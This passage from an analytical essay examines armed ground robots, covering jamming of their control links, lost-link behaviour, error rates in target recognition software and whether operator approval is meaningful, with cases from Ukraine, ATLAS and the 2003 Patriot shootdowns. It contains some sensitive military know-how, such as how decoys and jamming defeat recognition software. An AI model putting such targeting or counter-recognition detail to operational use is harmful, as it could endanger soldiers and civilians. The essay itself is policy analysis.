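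None of these accounts reports how often links failed. A Ukrainian commander told RBC-Ukraine that communication disappeared completely during one combat mission. A man called Eugene told CEPA, a Washington think tank, that trees and jamming disturb Starlink because a terminal needs GPS to find its satellites, and that heavy jamming can cut the link altogether. He also described a dangerous evacuation and said that of 100 missions like it, "95 would fail". That is his guess for one exposed route where the robot could also have been destroyed, so it doesn't measure link failures.

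Links also fail when the company that runs them changes the settings. On the night of 14 October 2026, terminals on Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began losing their connection on Ukrainian drones that exceeded a speed limit, which varied from 72 to 161 kilometres an hour. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) attributes the limits to a White House request, though a drone specialist interviewed for the article did not rule out a software fault. Some units lost drones worth millions of dollars before the limits ended a week later, according to *Starlink* (2026), an article in the Greek business paper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. Ground robots drive too slowly to exceed these limits, but a robot like the one at the intersection depends on drones to find its targets.

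### Whether any of Ukraine's robots fired by themselves

Published accounts of armed ground robots in Ukraine describe people controlling them. Noone reports that operators near Dobropillya, in eastern Ukraine, used three drones and two armed ground robots to kill a squad of five Russian soldiers. In a Ukrainian brigade's account of an attack on an armoured vehicle, an operator spotted the vehicle on a thermal camera, and then "the Droid opened fire", in the words of Defence Blog's *Ukrainian armed UGV destroys Russian armored vehicle*. That wording does not make clear who fired the weapon, but the brigade does not claim that the robot chose the target.

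Some of these robots already have software that could do more. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Droid TW 7.62 UGV Helps Repel Russian Assault* describes a smaller DevDroid robot as having AI for "autonomous target detection, acquisition, and tracking". The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says DevDroid's software helps operators detect enemy soldiers at longer range. Both descriptions could fit a semi-autonomous weapon.

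In April 2026, RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* found that most ground robots were still remotely operated and that their autonomy covered specific tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions. Olena Kryzhanivska, a defence analyst, told Washington Technology that Ukrainians oppose letting ground robots decide to kill because children and elderly people still live in the combat areas. Units and manufacturers have little reason to publicize a robot that decided to kill on its own, so one could exist without appearing in the public record. But public reports do show armed robots fighting for long periods under heavy jamming while a person fired their weapons.

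### Ways to keep the soldier connected

A fibre-optic cable cannot be jammed, but it limits how far the robot can go, and RAND notes that a blast, shrapnel or rough ground can cut it. A cable suits a robot that guards one intersection for six weeks much better than an RCV that manoeuvres ahead of tanks, whose tracks could cut the cable.

A relay on a drone has a clear line of sight to both the robot and the control vehicle, which avoids most of the signal loss near the ground. But the enemy can shoot the drone down, and someone has to replace it when its battery runs out. Ground robots can also relay signals for one another, as Euromaidan Press' *From trenches to dugouts, Ukraine's advanced UGVs execute missions* describes.

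Several radios help if they fail for different reasons. *Ukraine's army is turning Humvees into remote-controlled vehicles connected by Starlink* (Amir, 2026) describes a conversion kit that uses Starlink with a radio as backup. On 14 October, one Ukrainian battalion's ordinary Starlink terminal kept working while its Starshield terminals failed, a soldier told Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. Having both kinds of terminal would not have helped against a jammer that drowned out both services.

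The crew can also move closer. If the control vehicle in the jamming example closed to 1 kilometre behind the RCV, its commands would arrive 16 times stronger, and the limit on the video link would roughly triple, even with the control vehicle nearer the jammer. Russia seems to have done something similar. SpaceX cut off Russian forces' Starlink terminals in February 2026. In March a Ukrainian commander said that soldiers now accompanied many Russian ground robots, which his unit took to mean that the soldiers were steering them by hand (Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s ground drones lost Starlink*). His claim needs caution because he was describing his enemy. If he is right, Russia responded to losing its best link by sending people forward instead of letting its robots choose targets, which exposed those people to the danger the robots should have spared them.

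Finally, the robot can send still images instead of video. At the 145 kilobits a second of the jamming example, a 50-kilobyte picture would take just under three seconds to arrive. A truck doing 30 kilometres an hour moves about 25 metres in that time. A still picture may be enough to recognise a tank, but it is much worse for judging a person, because it can't show whether a man is raising his rifle or putting it down.

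### What the robot can do when the link fails

None of these methods is certain to work, so designers have to decide what the robot does without a link. The 2023 directive no longer contains a specific rule for this. The table lists the main choices, from least to most autonomous.

| Lost-link behaviour | What the software does alone | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Brakes and makes the gun safe | The robot sits still where drones can find it |
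| Withdraw | Drives back along its recorded route until the link returns | It hits something that has moved into its path |
| Hold fire | Continues its route and keeps watching | Nearby soldiers lose the gun they were relying on |
| Finish a target already chosen | Tracks that target and fires | Nobody can call off the shot |
| Defend against drones | Finds, selects and shoots at drones | It hits a friendly drone, or stray rounds hit people |
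| Search an approved area | Finds, selects and attacks ground targets | It attacks something no soldier would have chosen |

The options to stop, withdraw or hold fire differ in how the robot drives, but the robot does not shoot under any of them. The other options concern the gun, so a designer could combine them with any way of driving. For example, a robot could withdraw while shooting at drones.

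When a robot loses its control link, the simplest option is to stop, which Ukraine's Humvee kit does automatically, according to Amir. Beskrestnov warns that a robot without a link either stops or enters an uncontrolled state. Either outcome endangers the robot, because Russian drones destroy most of the ground robots Ukraine loses, according to the Modern War Institute. Defence against drones is therefore a more urgent reason for autonomy than attacks on trucks or tanks.

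Attack drones such as the early Switchblade 600 are the best precedent for completing a strike on a target that a person has chosen. In a CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande describe automatic target recognition and navigation assistance as routine in Ukraine, but they do not report how often such drones hit the right target after losing contact.

Accounts conflict on drones that go further. Noone writes that full autonomy is "increasingly the case" among drones on both sides, but Bondar and Mande think no one has fielded it end to end. They consider Russia's V2U drone the closest. Many drones that people call autonomous probably only navigate or finish an attack by themselves. A robot's gun could finish an attack more easily than a drone could if the target stays in view, because a burst takes seconds while a drone may still have a long way to fly.

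### How often an outage would interrupt a shot

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose the link is working when a truck appears, and the soldier needs it for 20 seconds to identify the truck, select it, aim and fire. Outages begin at random, on average every two minutes. The chance that none begins during the engagement is e^(−20/120), or about 85%.

If the robot can finish attacking a target the soldier has already chosen, the soldier needs the link only until making that choice. The last column assumes the link is needed for the first 12 of the 20 seconds.

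| Average time between outages | Soldier connected for all 20 seconds | Robot finishes the chosen target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 97% | 98% |
| 2 minutes | 85% | 90% |
| 1 minute | 72% | 82% |
| 30 seconds | 51% | 67% |
| 10 seconds | 14% | 30% |

Letting the robot finish an engagement makes little difference when outages are rare. When outages come every 30 seconds, it prevents about a third of the failures. When they come every 10 seconds, most engagements fail either way.

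The length of the outages also matters, because the link may already be down when the truck appears. If the link works for two minutes at a time on average and then fails for 30 seconds, it is up 80% of the time, and the chance of an uninterrupted engagement falls from 85% to about 68%. If each outage lasted 90 minutes, like the longest on the Uran-9, the link would be up about 2% of the time.

The example's weakest assumption is that outages come at random. Trees and buildings might cause roughly random outages as a robot drives past them, but an enemy will jam the link during an attack. The link may work almost perfectly all week and fail in the ten minutes when the soldiers need the gun. Its average availability over the week would then badly overstate the chance of finishing an engagement during those ten minutes.

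### What jamming compels

Short or occasional outages are a weak reason to let a robot choose its own targets. A soldier can often wait a few seconds and try again, a second radio can cover some of the gaps, and the robot can finish attacking a target the soldier has already chosen. For a robot that guards a fixed position, a cable avoids most of the problem.

A moving robot that loses its link for an hour first needs to drive itself out of danger and back into contact. It can hold its fire until the link returns, unless drones attack it before then.

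The case for autonomous attacks on ground targets is much stronger when the enemy jams continuously, the robot is too far forward for a cable or a relay, new targets keep arriving, and nobody else can fire at them. The Army planned to send RCVs ahead of its crewed armour, where they could well meet these conditions. Even then, commanders could accept that a robot can't fire when it loses its link, as people who want a soldier to make the decision would prefer, or use robots in places where a link can survive.

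How often armies will face such conditions depends partly on how much the enemy loses by jamming. A powerful jammer gives away its position whenever it transmits. Ukrainian drone operators have repeatedly destroyed Russia's expensive, truck-sized jammers, according to Noone, and Russia is working with China on other ways to block Starlink. If the two countries find a cheap one, Ukraine's success with remote control will be much weaker evidence for what other armies can do. Because of that risk, Tollast expects the Ukrainians to work hard on fully autonomous ground robots, and thinks they will probably succeed.

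RAND calls autonomous driving on a battlefield a "massive challenge" because the computing power it needs either makes the robot more expensive or has to reach it over the same vulnerable link. Software that identifies vehicles in video may be ready sooner. An army that fields robots quickly could therefore end up with ones that can't drive themselves out of a jammed area but can choose targets there.

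## Whether software can recognise lawful targets on land

A robot that chooses its own targets in a jammed area has to distinguish lawful targets from everything else its camera sees. Recognition software can already pick out many vehicles, and a few published tests give a rough idea of how often it fails. Telling whether a target is lawful is harder, because the law protects some people and vehicles that look just like legitimate targets.

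### From labelled pictures to an alert

To build recognition software, people draw a box round every tank, truck or person in thousands of images and label it. Engineers then train a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers, by changing those numbers until its boxes and labels match the human ones. One algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven. Maven is the Pentagon's best-known programme for finding objects in military images, and most of the publicly available figures come from it.

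For each new image, the trained network produces boxes with labels and confidence scores between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 for "tank" means that the contents of the box closely resemble the tanks in the training images. It can be read as a 90% chance that the box contains a tank only if engineers have checked the scores against new images and corrected them. Snow or an unfamiliar landscape can make the scores unreliable again.

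Engineers also set a threshold, and the software discards any box that scores below it. With a low threshold, the software finds more real tanks but also mistakes more sheds and hay bales for tanks. A low threshold can make sense when a soldier checks the screen, because dismissing a shed takes a few seconds. A gun that fires by itself needs a much higher threshold, so it will miss tanks that the same software would have shown to a gunner.

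A single accuracy figure means little because target recognition software can make different kinds of error. The U.S. Army's request to industry, *AI Based ATR (ABA) Technologies for Radar*, listed the probability of detection, the probability of identification and the false alarm rate as separate measures. Software might detect nearly every vehicle but confuse tanks with tractors, or do both jobs well and still raise a false alarm for one barn in three.

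### Why land is harder than air or sea

Aircraft in flight and ships are easier for software to recognise than most land targets because they usually have only sky or water behind them. The Harpy drone could work alone because it homed on radar transmissions, which trucks and houses don't give off. Parked aircraft are also fairly easy to recognise. A bomber is large and stands on open concrete, and few civilian objects on a military airfield look like one. When Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with drones in June 2025, the drones' software could identify and prioritise targets even after the pilot's radio signal dropped, Just Security reports, although operators still chose the final target groups on their screens.

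On land, military vehicles appear among sheds, boulders, tractors and burnt-out wrecks. Crews hide them under trees or netting and in barns, so a camera may capture only part of a vehicle. Battle damage also changes a vehicle's outline. Maven's algorithms performed poorly on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets, and in Ukrainian snow.

Thermal cameras are the main kind of camera on ground tactical vehicles, according to *YOLOatr* (2025). They work at night, but their images depend on temperature. A tank that has driven for an hour has a hot engine deck, while one that has stood in the sun all afternoon may be as warm as the rocks beside it.

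Software may correctly identify a vehicle's type without identifying whose it is. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks such as the T-72, so recognising a T-72 is not enough to determine whether to attack it. Soldiers and farmers also drive the same models of pickup. Armies can share the positions of their own vehicles, but a robot whose communications are jammed has only the positions it received before the jamming.

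Decoys are a further problem because their makers copy the features that engineers train the software to recognise. In one US exercise at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, an algorithm identified an inflatable tank in commercial satellite images, and a Marine missile system then struck it, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The strike counted as a success because the inflatable was the intended target. An enemy could use a similar inflatable as a decoy, and attacking it would waste a missile and reveal the launcher's position.

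### Why people are harder than vehicles

The law protects surrendering and badly wounded soldiers only while they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape, and civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. These rules depend on what a person is doing or is able to do, and neither has a fixed appearance. A badly wounded soldier crawling to a ditch for shelter wears the same uniform as an unhurt one crawling there to fire. Software could correctly label both as a "person" with 97% confidence, though only the unhurt soldier is a lawful target.

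Distance makes this worse. For example, a thermal camera with an image 640 pixels wide and a 10-degree field of view covers about 175 metres at a range of 1 kilometre, or fewer than 4 pixels per metre. A 7-metre tank seen side on is about 26 pixels long. A standing man is 6 pixels high and 2 wide, and his rifle is much thinner than one pixel. Zooming in to 1 degree gives ten times the detail, enough to make out raised arms, but the camera then covers only about 17 metres of road.

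Better cameras would give the software more detail. If engineers also trained it on video instead of single pictures and labelled examples of surrender, it might recognise a man who stands in the open with his hands up. Other cases would still be unclear. A frightened soldier may drop his rifle and lie flat, wave whatever cloth he has, or keep walking towards the gun because he thinks he is supposed to. Real footage of such moments is scarce, so engineers would have to stage much of it. An enemy could also learn which gestures make the robot hold its fire and fake them, which the law forbids. Soldiers face that trick too, but they can call out to the man, wait, or ask someone with a better view.

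Vehicles are easier to recognise as lawful targets, though shape alone isn't always enough. A farm truck carrying shells to an artillery position is a lawful target, while a military truck of the same model that serves as a marked ambulance normally isn't. An enemy tank is the simplest case, provided its crew hasn't surrendered.

### What the published tests found

*Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (Ratches, 2011), written by an Army researcher after decades of work on the technology, found its performance "largely deficient compared to the requirements", mainly because targets are hard to find in realistic surroundings. Neural networks have since replaced most of the methods he reviewed, so his verdict is out of date, but targets are still hard to find in those surroundings.

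Accounts of Maven's early accuracy differ. Trajectory's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week into its first combat trials, at the end of 2017. Kraus (2026), drawing on Manson's book, reports in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it, and that more than half of its early detections were wrong. The two accounts may describe different places and versions of the software. But both figures could be true of the same system, if 80% was the share of real objects it labelled correctly and the other figure was the share of its alerts that were false.

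A Bloomberg report of February 2024 gives the clearest comparison with people. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, while analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps were right 84% of the time, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. The software did worse outside deserts, which dominated its training images. These figures are at least two and a half years old and don't include false alerts. They also come from images taken from above, whereas the sensors on an armed RCV view targets from ground level, through grass and fences.

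The drop in performance outside deserts is typical. In remarks reproduced in Deep Blue Horizon (2017), Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw Maven in 2017, said that the first place the team deployed the software differed from its training video, for example by having more scrub, fewer buildings or unfamiliar animals. He said the software still worked, but the team needed the first five days to refine it. A robot that has lost its link can't receive a refined version. In 2021 and 2022, Maven's staff cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. The Modern War Institute's *MWI Autonomy Papers 2* (January 2026) still held that algorithms identify patterns reliably only where conditions match their training. Similarly, for infrared images from drones, *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) reports that differences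 in weather, place, altitude and sensor make it hard to build a detector that works well across all of them.

There are even fewer figures for the Army's trials on ground vehicles. During the Ivy Sting 2 exercise in 2025, the 4th Infantry Division used recognition software to call for artillery fire. Its commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, said that soldiers had spent the previous week training the software on "hulks", the old vehicles on the division's firing range. According to ExecutiveGov, the software then performed well on single targets but had yet to be tested on several at once. Since the soldiers apparently trained it on the same wrecks that it later had to find, its success is weak evidence that it could recognise a moving tank at the edge of a wood.

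Other trials come closer to an armed robot. BAE Systems told Breaking Defense (2025) in December that it would show its recognition software on Bradleys and other armoured vehicles at two Army exercises. In June 2026, the Army tested fire-control software with "weapon autonomy" at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, on a remote weapon station, the kind of mount RCVs carry. The only public record is a captioned photograph (Kowal (2026), in *Tech Test*). The Army's C5ISR Center, which develops sensors and targeting software, had worked mainly on ground platforms before it began moving aided target recognition to small drones, according to the U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*. It has since tried the drone version with an operational unit and plans a live flight test at Yuma, Arizona. ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition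 for Drones* reports that the Army trains these models on images from many environments so that they can find camouflaged targets.

None of these accounts includes a detection rate or a false alarm rate. The Army may well have measured both, and it has a good reason to keep them secret, since an enemy who knew which conditions make the software fail would create those conditions.

The list of Army programmes in the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing, has no entry for target recognition software or for an RCV, which isn't surprising after the RCV's cancellation. The report covers a related project, a family of air-launched drones that the Army wanted to detect and identify threats by themselves. The Army cancelled the drones' operational demonstration, planned for summer 2024, because the technology was immature. It later moved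 the project to a faster purchasing route, and DOT&E stopped overseeing it. Across all programmes, DOT&E considered testing adequate in 16 of its 26 evaluations that year. One of its common reservations was that test plans covered too few of the places where a system might fight, including arctic and tropical ones. Such omissions matter a great deal for software that performs worse in unfamiliar surroundings.

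Outside researchers have little data to work with. *YOLOatr* attributes the shortage of labelled military infrared images to confidentiality. *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a standard set of 2,595 military vehicle images, about a quarter of what one Maven algorithm might need for training, and a set of 200 simulated desert scenes. Even a perfect score on a small set is weak evidence. If software flagged none of 200 harmless objects as targets, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

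### Ten enemy vehicles among a thousand objects

An error rate of 1.5% is significant on a battlefield where most objects are harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that software finds 95% of enemy vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. If a robot's camera passes over 1,000 objects, 10 of which are enemy vehicles, the software would on average correctly flag 9 or 10 vehicles and wrongly flag about 20 other objects.

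If software scans 1,000 objects, 10 of them enemies, and flags 95% of the enemies and 2% of the other objects, it will produce an average of 9.5 correct alerts and 19.8 false ones. Only about one in three of the 29.3 alerts will be correct. Even if the software's error rates are the same everywhere, the share of correct alerts changes with the number of enemies present.

| Enemy vehicles among 1,000 objects | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
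|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 20 | 5% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| 100 | 95 | 18 | 84% |
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 98% |

If a soldier checks each alert, false ones mostly waste time. At ten seconds each, 29 alerts take nearly five minutes, with more than three of those minutes spent on harmless objects. If the soldier approves every real target and rejects nine in ten false alerts, the gun fires at 9.5 enemy vehicles and 2 other objects. This result depends heavily on the soldier examining each alert, since a soldier who approves everything adds no protection.

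If nobody checks the targets, the gun would fire at about 20 wrong objects for every 9 or 10 right ones. Some of the wrong objects would be boulders, and others could be cars carrying families. Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero told CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) during a 2026 exercise in Morocco that there are already systems that decide when to fire without a person in the loop, though he wouldn't say whether anyone had used them in real operations.

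Engineers could raise the confidence threshold for flagging a target. Suppose the software then found only 70% of enemy vehicles but flagged just 0.1% of other objects. Among 10 enemy vehicles and 1,000 other objects, it would attack 7 vehicles and 1 wrong object, and miss 3 vehicles. Engineers could also require the software to flag the same object in many successive video frames, which would remove brief false alerts. But a shed that resembles a tank from the robot's position will resemble one in every frame, so the repeated alerts aren't independent evidence.

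The commander can also reduce mistakes by limiting where and when the robot may fire, which changes the proportion of military targets among the objects it encounters. On a closed road where intelligence suggests that half the traffic is military, the original software would be right in 98% of its shots. In a town with one enemy vehicle among 1,000 objects, 19 shots in 20 would be mistakes. Limits on area and time can therefore matter as much as better software, provided that the commander is right about who uses the road.

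### Soldiers also misidentify targets

People who favour more autonomy reply that soldiers make these mistakes too. The analysts in the Maven comparison misidentified or missed about one object in six. During the withdrawal from Kabul in 2021, a US drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians. A member of the Maven team later claimed that they would have lived if the military had applied AI to its drone video sooner. Another member of the team, who saw American troops hit by friendly fire in 2011, told Manson that "an algorithm would never have taken that shot". Kraus describes a raid in which Maven's software detected someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed.

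Software can notice things that people miss, but whether it would have prevented those deaths is guesswork. In Kabul, the Americans watching the drone video could see the car well enough but misjudged who the driver was and what he was loading, so software that correctly labelled the car would not have helped. The friendly-fire claim is more plausible, since recognising a particular vehicle or uniform is closer to what the software does, but nobody has tested the software against that incident.

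Army officials sometimes measure software by how often it agrees with people. They want the Army's software to agree with its analysts as much as 90% to 95% of the time, according to Dagens' *US Army says it is "drowning in data", forcing shift to AI*. If the analysts are right 84% of the time, as in the Maven tests, software that agrees with them on 95% of targets could be right 79% to 89% of the time. Colonel Jeff Pickler, who commands an Army task force, spoke of a possible need to process 1,500 targets a day in Europe. At that rate, 5% disagreement would mean 75 targets a day on which either the analyst or the software is wrong.

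A fair comparison would give soldiers and software the same scenes and the same time to decide, in weather and terrain absent from the software's training images. Testers would know what every object was. They would place civilians, friendly vehicles, decoys and people acting out a surrender among the targets, and count wrongful shots separately from misses. Otherwise, a system that finds 60% of targets and almost never shoots a bystander would look worse than one that finds 84% and often shoots bystanders.

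The test should also include a soldier using the software, because that is the main alternative the Army is developing. For a robot under jamming, testers would need to add a soldier working from a delayed still image and a gun that holds its fire. Holding fire would avoid wrongful shots, so testers would also need to record what happened to the troops relying on the gun.

Testers would also have to allow for mistakes that many robots share. If a gunner takes a farm truck for a military one, the gunner in the next vehicle may catch the error. Fifty robots with the same software may all make that mistake on the same day. Engineers can then correct all fifty with one update, if the robots are still in contact.

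## Whether approving a target proposed by software is a real human decision

When software finds a truck, aims the gun at it and waits for permission to fire, the soldier can refuse, and may know something the software doesn't, for example that a friendly unit has borrowed civilian trucks. If the soldier approves every proposal without looking, the gun fires at the same trucks it would have fired at without a soldier. Even then, the gun counts as semi-autonomous under the 2023 directive.

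### ATLAS and its list of targets

The Army tried to divide the work between gunner and software in the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System (ATLAS), an aid for the crews of tanks and other armoured vehicles. In a February 2019 notice quoted by Defense Daily, it asked companies for technology that would let vehicles "acquire, identify, and engage targets at least 3x faster" than crews could by hand. A news story soon described tanks becoming "AI-powered killing machines". In Breaking Defense's *Fear & Loathing In AI* (2019), Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, said the notice's wording was essentially the UN's definition of lethal autonomy. Soldiers use "engage" more loosely, and in Iraq a meeting with a tribal elder could count as an engagement. Within hours of the notice, Shanahan, by then head of the Pentagon's AI centre,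 contacted the Army to head off bad publicity.

The Army reworded the notice without changing the project. The defense secretary's office had suggested the new wording, according to Defense One's *US Military Changing ‘Killing Machine’ Robo-tank Program After Controversy* (2019). The added paragraph, reprinted in Quartz's *When is a killer robot tank not a killer robot tank?*, stated that autonomous functions in weapons "remain subject to" Directive 3000.09 and that the notice changed no policy. It did not commit the Army to having a soldier make the decision to fire. The 2012 version of the directive, then in force, did not require a soldier to make that decision if senior officials approved the weapon.

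Bob Stephan, the project officer, told Breaking Defense for *ATLAS* (2019) that the firing pin would never reach the weapon unless a soldier pressed a palm switch. The software would offer a list of "objects of interest", and the crew could add to it, delete from it or turn the software off. Russell replied that the Army could easily remove the approval step later. Even if the Army kept it, he said, a poorly designed screen or poor training could leave the gunner just pressing whatever button the software recommended.

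In October 2020 the Army showed reporters a demonstrator at Aberdeen Proving Ground, after changing "Automated" in its name to "Aided". The software controlled a 50 mm cannon on an uncrewed turret. For safety, the crew sat in a separate M113 connected by cables, an arrangement similar to an RCV crew's except that the link could not be jammed. C4ISRNET's *How the Army plans to revolutionize tanks with artificial intelligence* (2020) describes the steps involved.

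| Step | Software | Gunner |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Scans with an infrared sensor | Can also search |
| Identify | Shows a still image of each possible target | Checks whether it is a threat |
| Decide | Nothing yet; the Army planned to add ranking by threat | Taps one image |
| Aim | Turns the gun and recommends ammunition | Accepts or changes the settings |
| Fire | Nothing | Pulls the trigger |
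| Assess | Keeps listing possible targets | Judges whether the target is destroyed |

An Army video claimed that a gunner could engage three targets in the time one takes now. How this affects the gunner's judgment depends on which steps the software shortens. Suppose a crew takes 12 seconds per target, 8 of them spent turning the gun, measuring the range and choosing ammunition. If software does all of that, the gunner keeps 4 seconds to judge each target and still engages three in 12 seconds. But a gunner who turns the gun by hand is also looking at the target during those 8 seconds, so the software may cut the time spent looking at it.

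The reporter who tried the system for Breaking Defense (2020) found dummy soldiers and vehicles on its list of proposed targets, and a real pick-up truck. A still infrared image can't show whose truck it is. Forty-four soldiers had tried the system since August, but none had fired live ammunition with it, so the trials could show the Army whether soldiers liked the screen, but not how well they judged targets under fire. The Army also hoped such software would let one person do the work of commander and gunner. On Wingman, those were separate people, and both had to act before the gun fired.

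### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on software. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of it, acting on wrong advice and failing to act because the software raised no alarm. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject the software's advice even when they have evidence that it is more reliable than they are.

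The Army's Patriot air defence missiles can run in two modes. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorize each launch, and in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen.

John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, led the laboratory's work on the crews' vigilance afterwards. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) explains how the second shootdown happened. After the loss of the Tornado, which the system had classified as a radar-homing missile, commanders apparently wanted a second look before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but had crews keep the launchers on standby. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters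 ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the ballistic missile, found none, and hit the F-18.

The commanders had put a person back into the engagement, but that person did not realise that the order amounted to permission to fire. Requiring a soldier's approval does not protect anyone if the soldier misunderstands what the machine will do next.

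The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software and that the operating procedure was largely automatic. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas Patriot was defending. Patriot hit two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 sorties, but those were two of its 11 engagements, or 18%. Because enemy missiles were so rare, even a low error rate made a large share of the engagements mistaken, just as recognition software's alerts fill with harmless objects when enemies are rare.

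Besides over-trust, the board blamed the electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft, which "performed very poorly", and poor communications, which left batteries isolated. It judged Patriot's defence against the nine real missiles a substantial success. It recommended more operator oversight and control.

Hawley had warned of such accidents in an unpublished 1992 paper. He writes that the Pentagon's requirement for "positive human control" often meant little more than "a warm body" at the controls, and that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who gave the order. Hawley thought that was unfair, since the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged them to do. The Army has since taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley reported that similar errors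 still occurred in operational tests, especially when events did not go as scripted.

### Experiments with soldiers and cadets

The Army had trained Patriot crews to trust the machine, and Hawley considers that training too short for such a complex system. Recent experiments with military personnel found less over-trust, though none reproduced combat.

Kahn and colleagues surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries, of similar age and education. Each cadet identified a target in a hypothetical military scenario, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice from the software, according to Defense One (2026), and scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI.

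The study probably understates the danger for a gunner with a system like ATLAS. The cadets made their own judgments before they saw the advice, whereas ATLAS shows its list first. They also volunteered, took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey and were not under fire. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training helped but say they can't prove it. One of them, Horowitz, oversaw the 2023 update of the directive, which relies on trained operators.

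People can also err by trusting targeting software too little. *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real targeting aid. According to the abstract in Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, they tended to distrust the software, especially when an attack risked heavy collateral damage. Features that explained the software's advice reduced the distrust. This helps when the advice is right, but a persuasive explanation of a wrong label could do harm. The Australian Army Research Centre also found, in realistic simulations of lethal decisions, that people may give no weight to a decision aid's data.

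Distrusting software can also cause deaths. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and that the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

Whether soldiers trust software too much or too little seems to depend on their training, what they expect to happen if they are wrong, and how reliable the software has been, so these results don't show a general tendency either way. Better software can make over-trust worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more over-trust errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A gunner who has seen 200 correct labels in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely.

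### One soldier and several robots

An RCV operator who wants to examine a target may not have time. So far the Army has used several people per robot. Wingman had five people in the control vehicle for one robot, and at Fort Carson in 2020 twelve soldiers in two Bradleys ran four robots, though some of them had to run the Bradleys.

The 2024 exercise showed that a cavalry platoon needed a third control vehicle for its four RCVs. The soldiers were on reconnaissance and security missions, and Brigadier General Chad Chalfont, who commanded the Army's armour school, told Lacdan that they also had to learn to talk within the platoon while reporting to their company commander. The exercise therefore measured driving, scouting and radio work as well as the control of weapons, and it doesn't show how many targets one soldier could check. The Army's goal of having one soldier control many robots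 also covers drones, which the soldier would control from the same device.

By 2019, Army researchers had started a programme called Command of Robotic Systems to develop software that would filter what robots reported. They wanted robots to become "helpers instead of a ball and chain", as one of them told Lafontaine (2019) in *Army Futures leveraging mission command for effective Soldier, robot teams*. Their early evidence came from planning exercises in which two experienced sergeants worked through four scouting scenarios. Those exercises could show what scouts want from robots, but not how many targets a tired soldier can judge in a minute.

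As an illustration, if a soldier needs 15 seconds to check each proposed target and each robot proposes one target a minute, checking the targets from four robots takes 4 × 15 = 60 seconds of every minute, which is all the soldier's time.

Delays begin before the fourth robot is added, because proposals don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random, the average wait before the soldier starts checking a proposal is 15 × u / (2(1 − u)) seconds, where u is the share of the soldier's time that checking takes.

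| Robots | Share of time spent checking | Average wait | Most time available per target without a growing backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 2.5 seconds | 60 seconds |
| 2 | 50% | 7.5 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 3 | 75% | 22.5 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 4 | 100% | Keeps growing | 15 seconds |
| 6 | 150% | Keeps growing | 10 seconds |
| 8 | 200% | Keeps growing | 7.5 seconds |

With three robots, a truck moving at 30 kilometres an hour travels about 190 metres during the average wait. With six, the soldier must either leave a third of the proposals unchecked or cut each check to 10 seconds. The example sets aside no time for the soldier to drive, use the radio or look for anything the software has missed.

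Engineers could reduce the load by making the software propose fewer targets. In the earlier example of ten enemy vehicles among a thousand objects, the stricter threshold cut the alerts from about 29 to 8, which would reduce the soldier's checking time by nearly three quarters. But the software then missed three of the ten enemy vehicles instead of fewer than one. Adding a second soldier would halve the load without causing more misses, but would defeat the purpose of having one soldier control many robots.

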